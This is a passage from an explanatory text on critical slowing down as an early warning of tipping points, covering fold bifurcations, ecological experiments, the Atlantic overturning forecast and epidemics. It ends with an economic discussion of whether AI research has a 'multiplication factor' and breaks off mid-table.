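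The result also depends on which forecasts are graded. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous scorecard, had settled five predictions by August 2026 and counted four as misses, including claims that AI would replace radiologists by 2021 and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the highest-profile public predictions, so it is bound to find more overconfidence than Todd found among forecasting panels.

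Researchers could separate the explanations by asking forecasters where a stated growth rate would lead, and then how likely that rate is to last. Wrong answers to the first question would reveal exponential growth bias, while doubt that the rate will last would be a judgement about AI. If some forecasters answered anonymously and others under their own names, the difference between the two groups' answers would estimate the effect of social pressure.

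## Critical slowing down: how recovery weakens before a tipping point

A growing epidemic shows up in case counts, but a lake or a fishery can look much the same from year to year until it collapses, so even a correct extrapolation of its trend gives no warning. Some of these systems, however, take longer to recover from small disturbances before they collapse, which is called critical slowing down.

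### A valley that grows shallower

Imagine a ball at the bottom of a valley full of syrup, which keeps it from overshooting when it rolls. The bottom is the ball's steady state, where it stays if nothing moves it. A push up the slope is a disturbance, and afterwards the ball rolls back. If it starts at a distance y₀ from the bottom, its distance after a time t is

y = y₀ × e^(−st)

where s is the recovery rate. With s = 0.1 per year, the ball covers about 10% of the remaining distance each year. The recovery time, 1/s, is then ten years, after which 37% of the original distance is left.

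Now suppose the valley slowly gets shallower. The ball may rest in almost the same place, but the gentler slopes push it back more weakly, so s falls. If the valley becomes flat, s reaches zero and the ball stays wherever the last push left it.

According to *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), physicists first described this kind of slowing in magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. Wissel brought the idea into ecology in 1984, and about 20 years later researchers began using it to look for warnings of tipping points.

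### The fold bifurcation

The standard example of a bifurcation, or change in the number or stability of a system's steady states, is the fold. Its simplest equation is

dx/dt = a − x²

Here x is the state of the system, such as the size of a fish stock on a suitable scale, and a measures how favourable the conditions are. The state stops changing when x² = a, at x = √a and x = −√a. Above √a, x falls, and between the two values it rises, so √a is stable, like the bottom of the valley. Below −√a, x keeps falling. Since x moves away from −√a on both sides, −√a is the ridge at the valley's edge. As a decreases, the valley bottom and the ridge move towards each other until they meet at a = 0. When a is negative, neither exists and x falls wherever it starts. A real system would eventually settle into some other state, which this equation leaves out.

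To find the recovery rate, write x = √a + y, where y is a small deviation from the stable state. Substituting this into the equation gives

dy/dt = a − (√a + y)² = −2√a × y − y²

If y is small, y² is much smaller and can be ignored. The deviation then shrinks at the rate s = 2√a, which falls to zero as a does. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2023) uses the same equation, with random disturbances added, to model a system of currents that carries warm water north through the Atlantic.

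| Condition a | Stable state √a | Recovery rate 2√a | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.0025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | unlimited |

The distance from the stable state to the ridge is also 2√a, so in this equation, when the recovery rate halves, so does the largest push the system can recover from.

Because the recovery rate is proportional to the square root of a, most of the slowing comes late. When a has fallen from 1 to 0.25, the rate has only halved, and it does not fall to a tenth of its original value until a reaches 0.01. Someone who extended the recovery rate in a straight line would expect the threshold at a = 0 too late. The square of the rate, 4a, is better to plot because it falls in proportion to a. Plotting 1/M for a nuclear pile uses the same idea, but plotting the squared rate works only if the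 system is approaching a fold.

The equation is simple, but all systems with a fold behave similarly close to it (Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues, 2026, *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*). Many other bifurcations also involve slowing. Researchers mostly use the fold because it shows how a very small change in conditions can cause a large shift, though some critics think they overuse it (George, Kachhara and Ambika, 2021, *Early warning signals for critical transitions in complex systems*).

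### Reading the recovery rate from ordinary fluctuations

The most direct way to measure s is to push the system and time its return. Dakos and colleagues note that this requires a well-defined disturbance and a known steady state, and researchers often have neither. But weather and other chance events push most natural systems all the time, and the resulting fluctuations contain information about s.

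Suppose someone measures a system once a year and finds it a distance y above its steady state. By the next reading, recovery has reduced this deviation to e^(−s) × y, and new disturbances have added a random amount unrelated to y. The correlation between one reading and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is therefore

autocorrelation = e^(−s)

The variance, V, measures the size of the fluctuations. If new disturbances add σ² to it every year, recovery has to remove the same amount for V to stay level. In a short time dt, recovery shrinks every deviation by a share s × dt, and so shrinks its square by about 2s × dt. Gains and losses balance when σ² = 2sV, which gives

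V = σ²/(2s)

| Recovery rate s | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance if σ² = 1 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per year | 0.37 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 per year | 0.90 | 5 | 2.2 |

A tenfold fall in the recovery rate thus makes the variance ten times as large and the typical fluctuation about three times as large. In the fold equation, the recovery rate falls tenfold when a falls from 0.25 to 0.0025.

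Researchers usually look at both variance and autocorrelation because the variance also depends on σ². If storms become twice as strong, the variance of a lake's fluctuations can rise even though the lake recovers as fast as before. The autocorrelation does not depend on the size of the disturbances, as long as each is unrelated to the one before.

The interval between readings also matters. With daily readings, the autocorrelation would be 0.997 for s = 1 per year and 0.9997 for s = 0.1, which are too close to tell apart in practice. The interval needs to be about as long as the recovery time, or somewhat shorter.

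Slowing also makes the signals harder to measure. When recovery is slow, successive readings are more alike, so each adds less information. By Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's approximation, a variance estimated from 50 years of data has a standard error of about 20% if the recovery rate s is 1 per year, but 63% if s is 0.1 per year.

### Yeast populations on the edge of collapse

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, tested the theory on yeast, in which they could locate the fold by experiment. Yeast breaks down table sugar outside the cell, so each cell benefits from sugar its neighbours have digested. As a result, cells grow about 40% faster at medium densities than at low ones, and a population that becomes too sparse can die out.

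Every day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population into fresh sugar solution. At a dilution factor of 750, for example, they moved one part in 750, so the population had to grow 750-fold in a day to stay the same size. Raising the dilution factor had the same effect as raising the death rate.

They started populations at many different densities under each of eight dilution factors. At a factor of 250, every population survived. At factors between 500 and 1,600, populations that started above a critical density settled at a stable density, and those that started below it went extinct. As the dilution factor rose, the stable density fell and the critical density rose until the two met. At higher dilution factors, every population collapsed. The stable density corresponds to the valley bottom in the fold equation, and the critical density corresponds to the ridge.

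The researchers then let at least 46 copies of the population settle at each dilution factor and followed them for five days. The fluctuations began to grow at a factor of about 1,000, well before the fold, and their standard deviation eventually more than doubled. Above 1,200, the autocorrelation time, which in theory equals the recovery time, rose from less than two days to more than a week. If the disturbances stayed the same size, a 3.5-fold rise in recovery time should increase the standard deviation about 1.9-fold, so the two results are reasonably consistent. The researchers found no systematic change in how lopsided the fluctuations were, another proposed warning sign.

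This is strong evidence for the theory, because the researchers measured the fold directly rather than assuming it from a model. It is weaker evidence that the signals would give a warning in real time. Each population stayed at a fixed dilution factor, and the researchers could compare dozens of replicate populations, whereas a fishery manager has only one.

### Adding bass to a lake

Carpenter, Cole and colleagues looked for the same signals in a whole lake while they changed its food web (*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, 2011). The Michigan lake contained mostly small fish that eat plankton, and only about 39 adult largemouth bass, which eat small fish. The researchers added 12 bass in July 2008 and another 30 in two batches in the summer of 2009. They expected the bass to reduce the number of small fish, allowing larger animal plankton to spread and graze on the algae. A neighbouring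 lake already dominated by bass served as a comparison.

The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the lake held about 1,280 young bass. Small fish became scarcer, and by mid-August 2010 their numbers were similar to those in the neighbouring lake.

The team measured chlorophyll, a pigment that shows how much algae the water contains, over three summers. For each day, they used the previous 28 days of readings to estimate how strongly one day's level predicted the next. Subtracting this estimate from 1 gave a daily return rate, which should approach zero as recovery slows. This rate was close to zero for most of July 2009 and again until late July 2010. The variance was also high for most of 2009 and early 2010, at times far higher than in the neighbouring lake.

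Carpenter and colleagues conclude that the warning came more than a year before the transition was complete. But they did not locate the threshold, and the signals appeared while the food web was already changing, so the lake may have been less than a year from the point of no return. The experiment did not test whether removing bass at that stage would have reversed the change.

The team changed only one lake, so a peculiarity of that lake could have affected the result. But weather is an unlikely explanation, because the neighbouring lake had the same weather without the same signals. The team had also predicted the signals with a model before the experiment. They describe their conditions as ideal, with slow change, frequent measurements and a lake for comparison.

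### The same slowing near k = 1

A chain reaction below its threshold also has a steady state if a constant source feeds it. Suppose the source adds S neutrons in each generation. If there are N neutrons now, there will be kN + S in the next generation. At the steady level, N*, the number stays the same, so N* = kN* + S. Subtracting one expression from the other shows that the next generation's gap from the steady level is k × (N − N*). Each generation therefore closes a share 1 − k of the gap. If a generation lasts T, the settling time near the threshold is

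settling time = T/(1 − k)

The recovery time is ten generations at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999, and it grows without limit as k approaches 1. It equals the generation time, T, multiplied by the amplification of the source, M. The recovery time and M both grow because chains of fissions last longer before they die out.

Groh (2004), in *Supplement to Chapter 9 of Reactor Physics Fundamentals*, works through an example with a source of 1,024 neutrons per generation. When k rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the steady level rises from 2,048 to 2,560. The count reaches 2,252 after one generation and 2,375 after two. Closing 99% of the gap takes about nine generations at k = 0.6, but would take 458 at k = 0.99 and about 4,600 at k = 0.999. Groh assumes each generation lasts about 0.2 seconds to account for delayed neutrons, so these times are roughly 2 seconds, a minute and a half, and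 15 minutes.

Fermi noted in his report on Chicago Pile-1 that just below k = 1 the intensity took "a rather long time" to level off. Anyone who reads the counter before then will underestimate k. Suppose an operator raises k from 0.98 to 0.99, which should eventually increase the count from 50 to 100 times the source. After 20 generations, the count has reached only 59 times the source. If the operator takes this for the final level, they will calculate a k of 0.983 and think the threshold is much further away than it is. Fermi's team avoided this error in their nightly measurements during construction by leaving the foil in the pile until morning.

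The settling time does not depend on the strength of the source, so an operator who did not know that strength could still estimate k by timing how quickly the count levels off.

Diseases that keep arriving from outside behave the same way. *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (Brett, Drake and Rohani, 2017) models infected people arriving at a constant rate. If people stay infectious for a week on average, the number of cases settles in two weeks when R is 0.5, ten weeks when R is 0.9 and 50 weeks when R is 0.98. As R approaches 1, a single imported case is more likely to start a long chain of infections, so a chance rise in cases lasts longer.

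R = 1 is a transcritical bifurcation rather than a fold, and *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* confirms that critical slowing down precedes this type too. The recovery rate is proportional to 1 − k, so it has fallen by three quarters when k, starting from 0, reaches 0.75. Three quarters of the way to a fold, it would have fallen by only half.

### Conditions the method needs

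Critical slowing down can give a warning only if the system has a steady state, conditions change slowly, disturbances are small, and the recovery rate falls to zero at the threshold.

A system without a steady state has nothing to recover to. A savings account that grows every year does not settle back at an earlier balance after a withdrawal. Researchers can subtract a smooth trend from their data and study the fluctuations around it, but they can estimate a recovery rate from those fluctuations only if something pulls the system back towards the trend.

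Conditions have to change slowly compared with the recovery time, so that the system stays near its steady state and researchers can observe many recoveries before that state moves. Clarke and colleagues divide the time a system takes to respond by the time over which its conditions change, and the method needs this ratio to be well below 1. Assuming the climate changes substantially over 50 years, they estimate a ratio between 1 and 4 for the Amazon rainforest and between 20 and 300 for the Greenland ice sheet. Even slow change becomes too fast near the threshold, because the recovery time grows without limit there.

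Comparing many places at the same moment can help when conditions change quickly. In Clarke and colleagues' model, differences between places gave a reliable warning even then, provided the places influenced each other only weakly. Strongly linked places fluctuated together, and the warning disappeared.

Disturbances have to be small because the formulas ignore y², and because a large push can carry the system over the ridge while its recovery is still fast. Dai and colleagues exposed some of their yeast to a day of very salty water. Populations at low dilution factors recovered, but those at higher ones died out. The highest factor tested was 825, and fluctuations began to grow noticeably only at about 1,000, so the signals would have come too late for a shock that large.

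Finally, the recovery rate has to fall to zero, which depends on how the valley changes. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes describe an ecological model by Titus and Watson in which the valley gets narrower and steeper as the threshold approaches. Recovery then speeds up, and variance and autocorrelation both fall. Someone who expected them to rise would conclude that the population was becoming safer.

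## False alarms and missed transitions in the search for tipping points

A system that approaches a fold should recover more slowly from disturbances, which raises the variance and autocorrelation of its fluctuations. On real data, these signals can appear when a system is not about to tip (a false alarm, or false positive) or fail to appear before it tips (a missed transition, or false negative). Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. In the experimental populations of *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, an alarm that went off when indicators rose one standard deviation did so up to 16 days before a collapse, but its false-positive rate was over 50%. Requiring two standard deviations cut that rate to about 10%, but the alarm then detected at most 65% of the collapses.

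### What counts as a success

Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that applied such signals to real data. Ecology accounted for 44% of them, health for 23%, climate for 15%, and the social and physical sciences for the rest. Of the papers, 68% reported positive results, 25% mixed, 5% inconclusive and 3% negative. Most of the negative results came from ecology, followed by climate and health, and none came from the social or physical sciences. Signals that more than one paper had used performed similarly across fields.

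A positive result in this count means only that the researchers found a warning. Most of them studied systems they already knew had tipped, so their results don't show how often the same signal appears when no transition follows. A method that always gave a warning would score 100%. Dakos and colleagues also suspect that journals publish few failures.

*Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* found that market prices became more variable before every known crash it examined. But it also found seven strong rises in variability that were not followed by a crash.

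*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) included systems that had not tipped. The researchers took long plankton records from nine lakes and first tested which sudden changes were critical transitions. A change qualified only if plankton numbers jumped both over time and when plotted against temperature and nutrients, and also clustered around two separate levels. Only four records passed, each covering either the plant or the animal plankton of one lake. This gave the researchers 44 series with a transition and 242 without one.

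The best method combined several species and classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data (95% interval 38% to 77%) and 71% with yearly data (47% to 87%). Both intervals include 50%, so neither result was clearly better than a coin toss. With monthly data, one version of a machine learning model recognised 92% of the transitions but also raised false alarms on 80% of the series without one. If it ran on all 286 series, it would raise about 234 alarms, of which 40 (17%) would be right, compared with 15% for series picked at random.

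O'Brien and colleagues prepared the data in whatever way most helped each method recognise transitions, which made the test easier to pass. But the test also required a warning from every kind of plankton in a tipping lake, and theory predicts that some species show slowing much more clearly than others. The study is therefore stronger evidence against applying the signals without knowing the system than against the theory behind them.

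### Tipping by chance

A random shock can tip a system that is still stable. A coral reef may die in a single heatwave, for example, without having recovered any more slowly beforehand. Smaller disturbances can also add up by chance. For the fold equation from the previous section, dx/dt = a − x², with random disturbances of variance σ² per unit of time, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the average wait before chance carries the system over the ridge:

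waiting time = (π/√a) × e^(8a^(3/2)/(3σ²))

Suppose σ² is 0.3 and conditions worsen from a = 1 to a = 0.5. The recovery rate falls only from 2 to 1.4, but the average wait for chance to tip the system falls from about 23,000 units of time to about 100. The system may therefore tip before anyone can measure the slowing. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen simulated a system that takes 140 years to reach its threshold and estimated its variance in 50-year windows. The variance was a useful warning only from about 60 to about 20 years before the threshold. Any earlier, its rise was too small to detect, and any later, chance was likely to tip the system before it reached the threshold.

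Chance collapses can also make the signals look more reliable than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, so no bifurcation was approaching, but the population still collapsed in 266 of 1,000 runs. Variance and autocorrelation rose much more often in those 266 runs, measured up to just before the collapse, than in the full set.

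A stable population normally returns to its usual level, so it can reach the critical size only through an unlucky run of steps in the same direction. Each reading in such a run resembles the one before, which raises the autocorrelation, and the run ends far from the usual level, which raises the variance. Researchers who look for warning signals only in historical collapses are selecting these runs. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate R only from outbreaks that grew large enough to notice.

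The prosecutor's fallacy in the paper's title confuses two probabilities. A prosecutor may show that an innocent person would be very unlikely to match a description, but in a city of millions several innocent people may match it. Similarly, a chance collapse may be very unlikely in any one system but common in a collection of collapses. Experiments with many copies of a system, such as the yeast experiments, avoid the error because researchers can count the copies that survive.

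### Change too fast to follow

In rate-driven tipping, conditions move the stable state faster than the system can follow. A waiter can carry a marble in a bowl across a room, but if he jerks the bowl sideways, the marble goes over the rim, even though the bowl's shape hasn't changed.

The fold equation shows how it works. Suppose changing conditions move the steady state upwards at a speed v, so that

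dx/dt = a − (x − vt)²

Writing y = x − vt for the position relative to the moving conditions gives

dy/dt = (a − v) − y²

This is the original equation with a − v in place of a. If v is greater than a, the system cannot keep up with the changing conditions and tips, even though it would have a stable state if conditions stopped changing at any moment.

Reviews disagree about whether such tipping gives a warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes state that it gives none, while Dakos and colleagues think it can. In this example, the recovery rate is 2√(a − v). If the speed v increases gradually, recovery slows and the usual signals can appear, but if v jumps, there is no time for them.

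Fast change can also delay the warning before an ordinary fold. In *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026), a simulation drives 10,000 copies of a system quickly through its threshold. Variance and autocorrelation rise steeply just before the copies tip, long after conditions have passed the threshold. The signal is much weaker in a single record.

### Signals from the weather and the instruments

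Stronger disturbances can raise the variance even if recovery has not slowed. Since 2005, the Amazon has had three droughts of a kind expected only once in a century, and such droughts alter the forest's fluctuations whether or not it is losing stability. Dakos and colleagues suggest looking for the same signals in the rainfall. If they appear there too, the weather may be causing the changes in the forest. But this check is ambiguous in the Amazon, because the forest produces part of its own rain.

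A single event can raise both indicators. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) examined a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which included a huge volcanic eruption in 1257. Variance rose significantly over 24% of the earth's surface and autocorrelation over 20%. But neighbouring places share the same weather, and the overall pattern was not significant after the researchers allowed for this.

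Better instruments can also create a trend in autocorrelation. Suppose a system's true variance is 1 and its true autocorrelation is 0.9. If measurement errors add a variance of 1, the readings have a variance of 2 and an autocorrelation of 0.9/2, or 0.45. If a new sensor cuts the error variance to 0.1, the variance of the readings falls to 1.1 and their autocorrelation rises to 0.82. An analyst could mistake the rise in autocorrelation for a large loss of stability, although the fall in variance suggests another cause.

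Filling gaps in ocean records can produce a false warning of a tipping point. One widely used dataset fills places that have no readings with the average for 1971 to 2000, so the early decades, which have few readings, appear to vary less than they really did. As measurements replace the averages, variance and autocorrelation can rise together, as they would before a tipping point.

### Measuring the wrong variable

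When a system has many variables, only some combinations of them may recover more slowly as a tipping point approaches. A ball in a long trough returns quickly after a push up the side, but slowly after a push along the bottom. If the trough flattens lengthwise, an observer who measures only sideways movements will see no change. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) showed that this can happen even in fairly simple ecological models.

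The variable that matters is also often too hard to measure. Counting the bees in a hive means inspecting every comb at night, so researchers have proposed using the hive's temperature instead. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten hives. Five collapsed from a mite infestation and five survived after treatment. The study scored each signal by the chance that it was stronger in a randomly chosen collapsing hive than in a randomly chosen survivor, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

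| Signal | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

The simplest measure did best, though with so few hives the differences could easily be due to chance. Bees heat and cool their hive, and in several hives the temperature stayed steady for weeks while the colony shrank.

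### The Atlantic forecast

In 2023 Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen forecast that the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north, would most likely collapse around 2065, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109. According to earlier assessments based on climate models, a full collapse this century was unlikely.

Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so the forecast used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020, minus twice the global average to remove the effect of general warming. Variance and autocorrelation had both been above their earlier range since about 1970. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that the circulation was approaching a fold and that conditions had worsened at a constant rate since 1924, the starting year that best fitted the data. Under these assumptions, the square of the recovery rate falls in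 a straight line, so they could extend the line to zero.

The date is sensitive to how they corrected for warming. Subtracting the global average once instead of twice moves the estimate from 2065 to 2123, with an interval from 2075 to 2288. They subtracted it twice because that best matched more direct estimates of the circulation between 1957 and 2004. But a 58-year shift is large compared with the original interval.

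The assumption of a fold matters just as much. Lohmann points out that in several simple models the circulation loses stability through another kind of bifurcation, in which the recovery rate falls linearly. If the recovery rate has halved in 75 years, a fold would be 25 years away, because conditions have gone three quarters of the way to it, while the other kind of bifurcation would be 75 years away, because they have gone only halfway.

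The circulation may also have no abrupt threshold. In a simple model, Rietkerk and colleagues weakened the feedback that makes the circulation collapse, so that the flow declined smoothly and reversibly instead. Variance and autocorrelation still rose significantly. Lohmann notes that in several models where the circulation does collapse, its strength gives no warning beforehand. Even a perfect proxy for that strength might therefore be the wrong thing to measure.

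Simulations differ on how much warning the standard signals could give. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found up to 250 years of warning in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning* (2025) examined 50,000 simulated collapses. It found that 200 years ahead, the standard signals could not distinguish these runs from runs without a collapse.

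Other researchers have looked for signals specific to the Atlantic. Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, simulated a collapse and found that the amount of fresh water the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary reached a minimum beforehand. They concluded from observation-based data that the real circulation is heading towards tipping. *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) also argues that a tipping point is approaching. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2026), in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*, ran a simulation in which the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. They take the real Gulf Stream's northward drift since at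 least 1965 as indirect evidence that the circulation is weakening.

These signals have a clearer physical basis than a rise in variance, but their value depends on how often they also appear when no collapse follows. Rietkerk and colleagues raise this question about the freshwater signal. In September 2026 Lohmann still doubted that anyone could reliably distinguish an approaching collapse from a gradual or partial change. The evidence gives good reason to worry about the circulation, but it doesn't support predicting a date for its collapse.

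### Outbreaks as R approaches 1

Many of the health papers that Dakos and colleagues counted concern diseases that develop within a patient, such as cancer, so their success is weak evidence that the indicators work for epidemics. *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* tested the indicators more directly, using European countries in 2020. R was rising towards 1 before the second wave, so the indicators should have risen too, but they mostly fell.

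According to the study, this happened because the first wave had not finished dying out. Case numbers settle slowly when R is close to 1, and Europe had only a few months between the waves, during which R kept changing. The large fluctuations left over from the first wave were still shrinking, which hid any increase due to slowing.

Even if change were slow, warning signals could take years to become significant. When Proverbio and colleagues simulated one of the beehive models, which have the same type of threshold as an epidemic, a year of data never gave a lasting, significant signal, however often they sampled it. With much longer records, the signals took about 1,600 days to become significant.

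Near this type of threshold, the average level can be a simpler guide. If infected travellers keep arriving at a steady rate, total infections are five times as high when R is 0.9 as when it is 0.5. Health officials would probably notice this rise well before they could confirm a change in autocorrelation, though they would have to check that it wasn't caused by more infected travellers arriving.

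### How much a warning should change the odds

Rietkerk and colleagues propose treating a signal as one piece of evidence and combining it with what researchers already know. The rule is

odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal if a tipping point is near ÷ chance of the signal if not)

If an alarm catches 65% of collapses and goes off in 10% of safe systems, it is 6.5 times as likely to go off before a collapse as in a safe system. For a system with a 5% chance of being near a tipping point, the alarm would raise that chance to about 25%. If the false-alarm rate were 50%, the chance would rise only to about 6%.

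One hypothetical example uses a simple model of the Atlantic circulation. The early-warning indicator rises, and the trend passes the usual test of statistical significance. But that test compares the trend only with random fluctuations in an unchanging system. In the model, the same trend is about five times as likely if the circulation is declining smoothly as if it is approaching a tipping point. Experts who had put the chance of a tipping point at one in three should therefore lower it to 8.7%.

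The formula's inputs are hard to estimate. Rietkerk and colleagues suggest estimating the prior odds from climate models, records of past climates and expert judgement, and estimating the ratio from large sets of simulations with and without tipping. The simulations should also reproduce known flaws in the data, such as gaps and changes of instrument. Lohmann notes that this approach needs a realistic model of the system, whereas generic signals were appealing because they were supposed to work without one.

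Rietkerk and colleagues also recommend signals based on how a particular system works, such as an ice sheet's height together with its meltwater flow. *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment* suggests that such signals can give earlier warning. In the experiment, the animals' behaviour changed about two generations before the population declined, while fluctuations in population size grew about one generation before the decline.

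Someone has to decide what probability justifies an alarm. Rietkerk and colleagues argue that even a fairly low probability may justify one when the consequences would be catastrophic, but they warn that predicting a collapse that doesn't happen could damage public trust. In their view, the case for cutting emissions doesn't depend on that decision, because gradual warming is already causing serious harm.

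## Does AI research have a multiplication factor?

Fermi could bring his pile to the threshold safely because he could measure its multiplication factor, k. If AI research had such a number, people could track it to know how close AI was to improving itself without human help. Nobody has measured one, and it isn't clear that a single number of this kind exists.

### The argument from the pile

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, used the story of Chicago Pile-1 to argue that a process that feeds its output back in as input can run very regularly and still behave very differently after one small addition. A pile with a neutron multiplication factor (k) of 0.9994 looks almost the same as one with a k of 1.0006, but only the second can sustain a reaction. Someone who assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong. Yudkowsky applied this to self-improving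 AI, asking what an AI's "average neutron multiplication factor" would be.

The argument is strongest when it includes the human researchers. Suppose they find ten improvements to an AI system every month, and each improvement makes the system good enough at research to find k more. With k at 0.5, the total settles at 20 a month, and with k at 0.9 it settles at 100, just as a nuclear pile below its critical threshold amplifies a steady source of neutrons. Progress is faster than it would be with the researchers alone, but it would fade if they stopped work. Once k passes 1, improvements keep coming without them. This doesn't require a sudden discovery or a superhuman machine. One more ordinary upgrade could raise k smoothly past 1, and someone who watched only the pace of progress would notice no distinct change at that point.

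Yudkowsky made a bolder claim a week later. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that improves other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" (his word for explosive self-improvement) when people turn it on itself. He thought anything resembling human-scale progress was extremely unlikely. The pile doesn't support this. With a steady neutron source, it can stay at any level below the threshold indefinitely, and just above the threshold Fermi's pile still grew slowly enough for people to control it by hand. AI research that still depends partly on people could stay in a similar middle range for years.

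The sudden arrival of the atomic bomb is not a reason to expect AI to arrive just as suddenly. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, and that by 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as effective. This jump happened because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, with no energy source in between. Chemical explosives also depend on chain reactions, so the chain reaction alone can't explain the jump, and Grace sees nothing in AI that obviously corresponds to the jump. Yudkowsky's comparison is about a different change, in which a single pile goes from nearly inert to highly reactive as people add material.

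A more serious problem is that progress in AI research can change k itself. In a pile, the uranium and graphite determine k, and k determines how fast the number of neutrons grows, but the neutrons don't add more uranium or graphite. A better AI system is also better at research, so each round of progress may raise k for the next round. It may also lower k by using up the easiest improvements.

Chernobyl is a closer parallel than Chicago in this respect, because the reaction there raised its own k by boiling the cooling water. An AI feedback loop that quickly runs out of easy improvements would be more like a TRIGA research reactor, whose heat brings k back down. Even a perfect measurement of k today would therefore be little help in predicting where AI is heading. Knowing whether k rises or falls as AI improves would help more.

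Yudkowsky called his own analogy inexact. He wrote that a programmer can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so a self-improving AI would grow less smoothly and predictably than a uranium pile. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked instead about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", which is close to the question economists now study.

### The feedback exponent

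The standard model of an AI feedback loop is

dA/dt = cA^r

where A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it improves, c is a constant and r is the feedback exponent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows how r follows from a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995. In that theory, progress depends on the number of researchers, L, and on how much they have already discovered:

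dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

δ is the productivity of each researcher. λ (lambda) measures the return to adding more of them. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.7, they make it only about 1.6 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate falls by about 30% every time A doubles.

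Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that A measures how efficiently they use computing power. A fixed amount of computing power, C, can then run a workforce proportional to A, so L = C × A. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

so r = 1 + λ − β. Each time A doubles, the AI workforce doubles too, which multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^λ. Ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth accelerates.

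The table shows what happens if the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 21 months | 42 months | 20 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

With r at 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that A reaches infinity after 7.7 years, so the model must stop applying before then. With r at 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last, but A still grows about a thousandfold in 20 years, and its curve still bends upwards on an ordinary graph.

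Below its threshold, a fission chain reaction without an outside source dies out as its neutrons are lost. But a better algorithm remains available after someone has used it, so AI can keep improving even when r is below 1. An AI feedback loop too weak to accelerate could still change the world a great deal.

The three curves are also hard to tell apart early on. The second doubling ends after 25.8 months if r is 0.8, 24 months if r is 1, and 22.4 months if r is 1.2. A measure of AI progress would have to be very precise to distinguish them reliably after two years.

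### Estimates close to the threshold

Many papers use r for a different quantity, the returns ratio λ/β, which is the number of times AI efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It has the same threshold as the feedback exponent, because both are above 1 whenever λ is larger than β, but the two numbers otherwise differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the returns ratio is 1.2 and the feedback exponent is 1.1. The published estimates below are all returns ratios, so an estimate of 1.2 does not imply the growth shown in the last row of the table above.

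Researchers estimate the ratio from past data by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools several estimates and finds that AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient every year at a fixed set of tasks. Research staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has therefore doubled 1.33 times a year and staff 1.24 times, which gives a ratio of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

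Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues.

| Basis of the estimate | Central estimate | Range |
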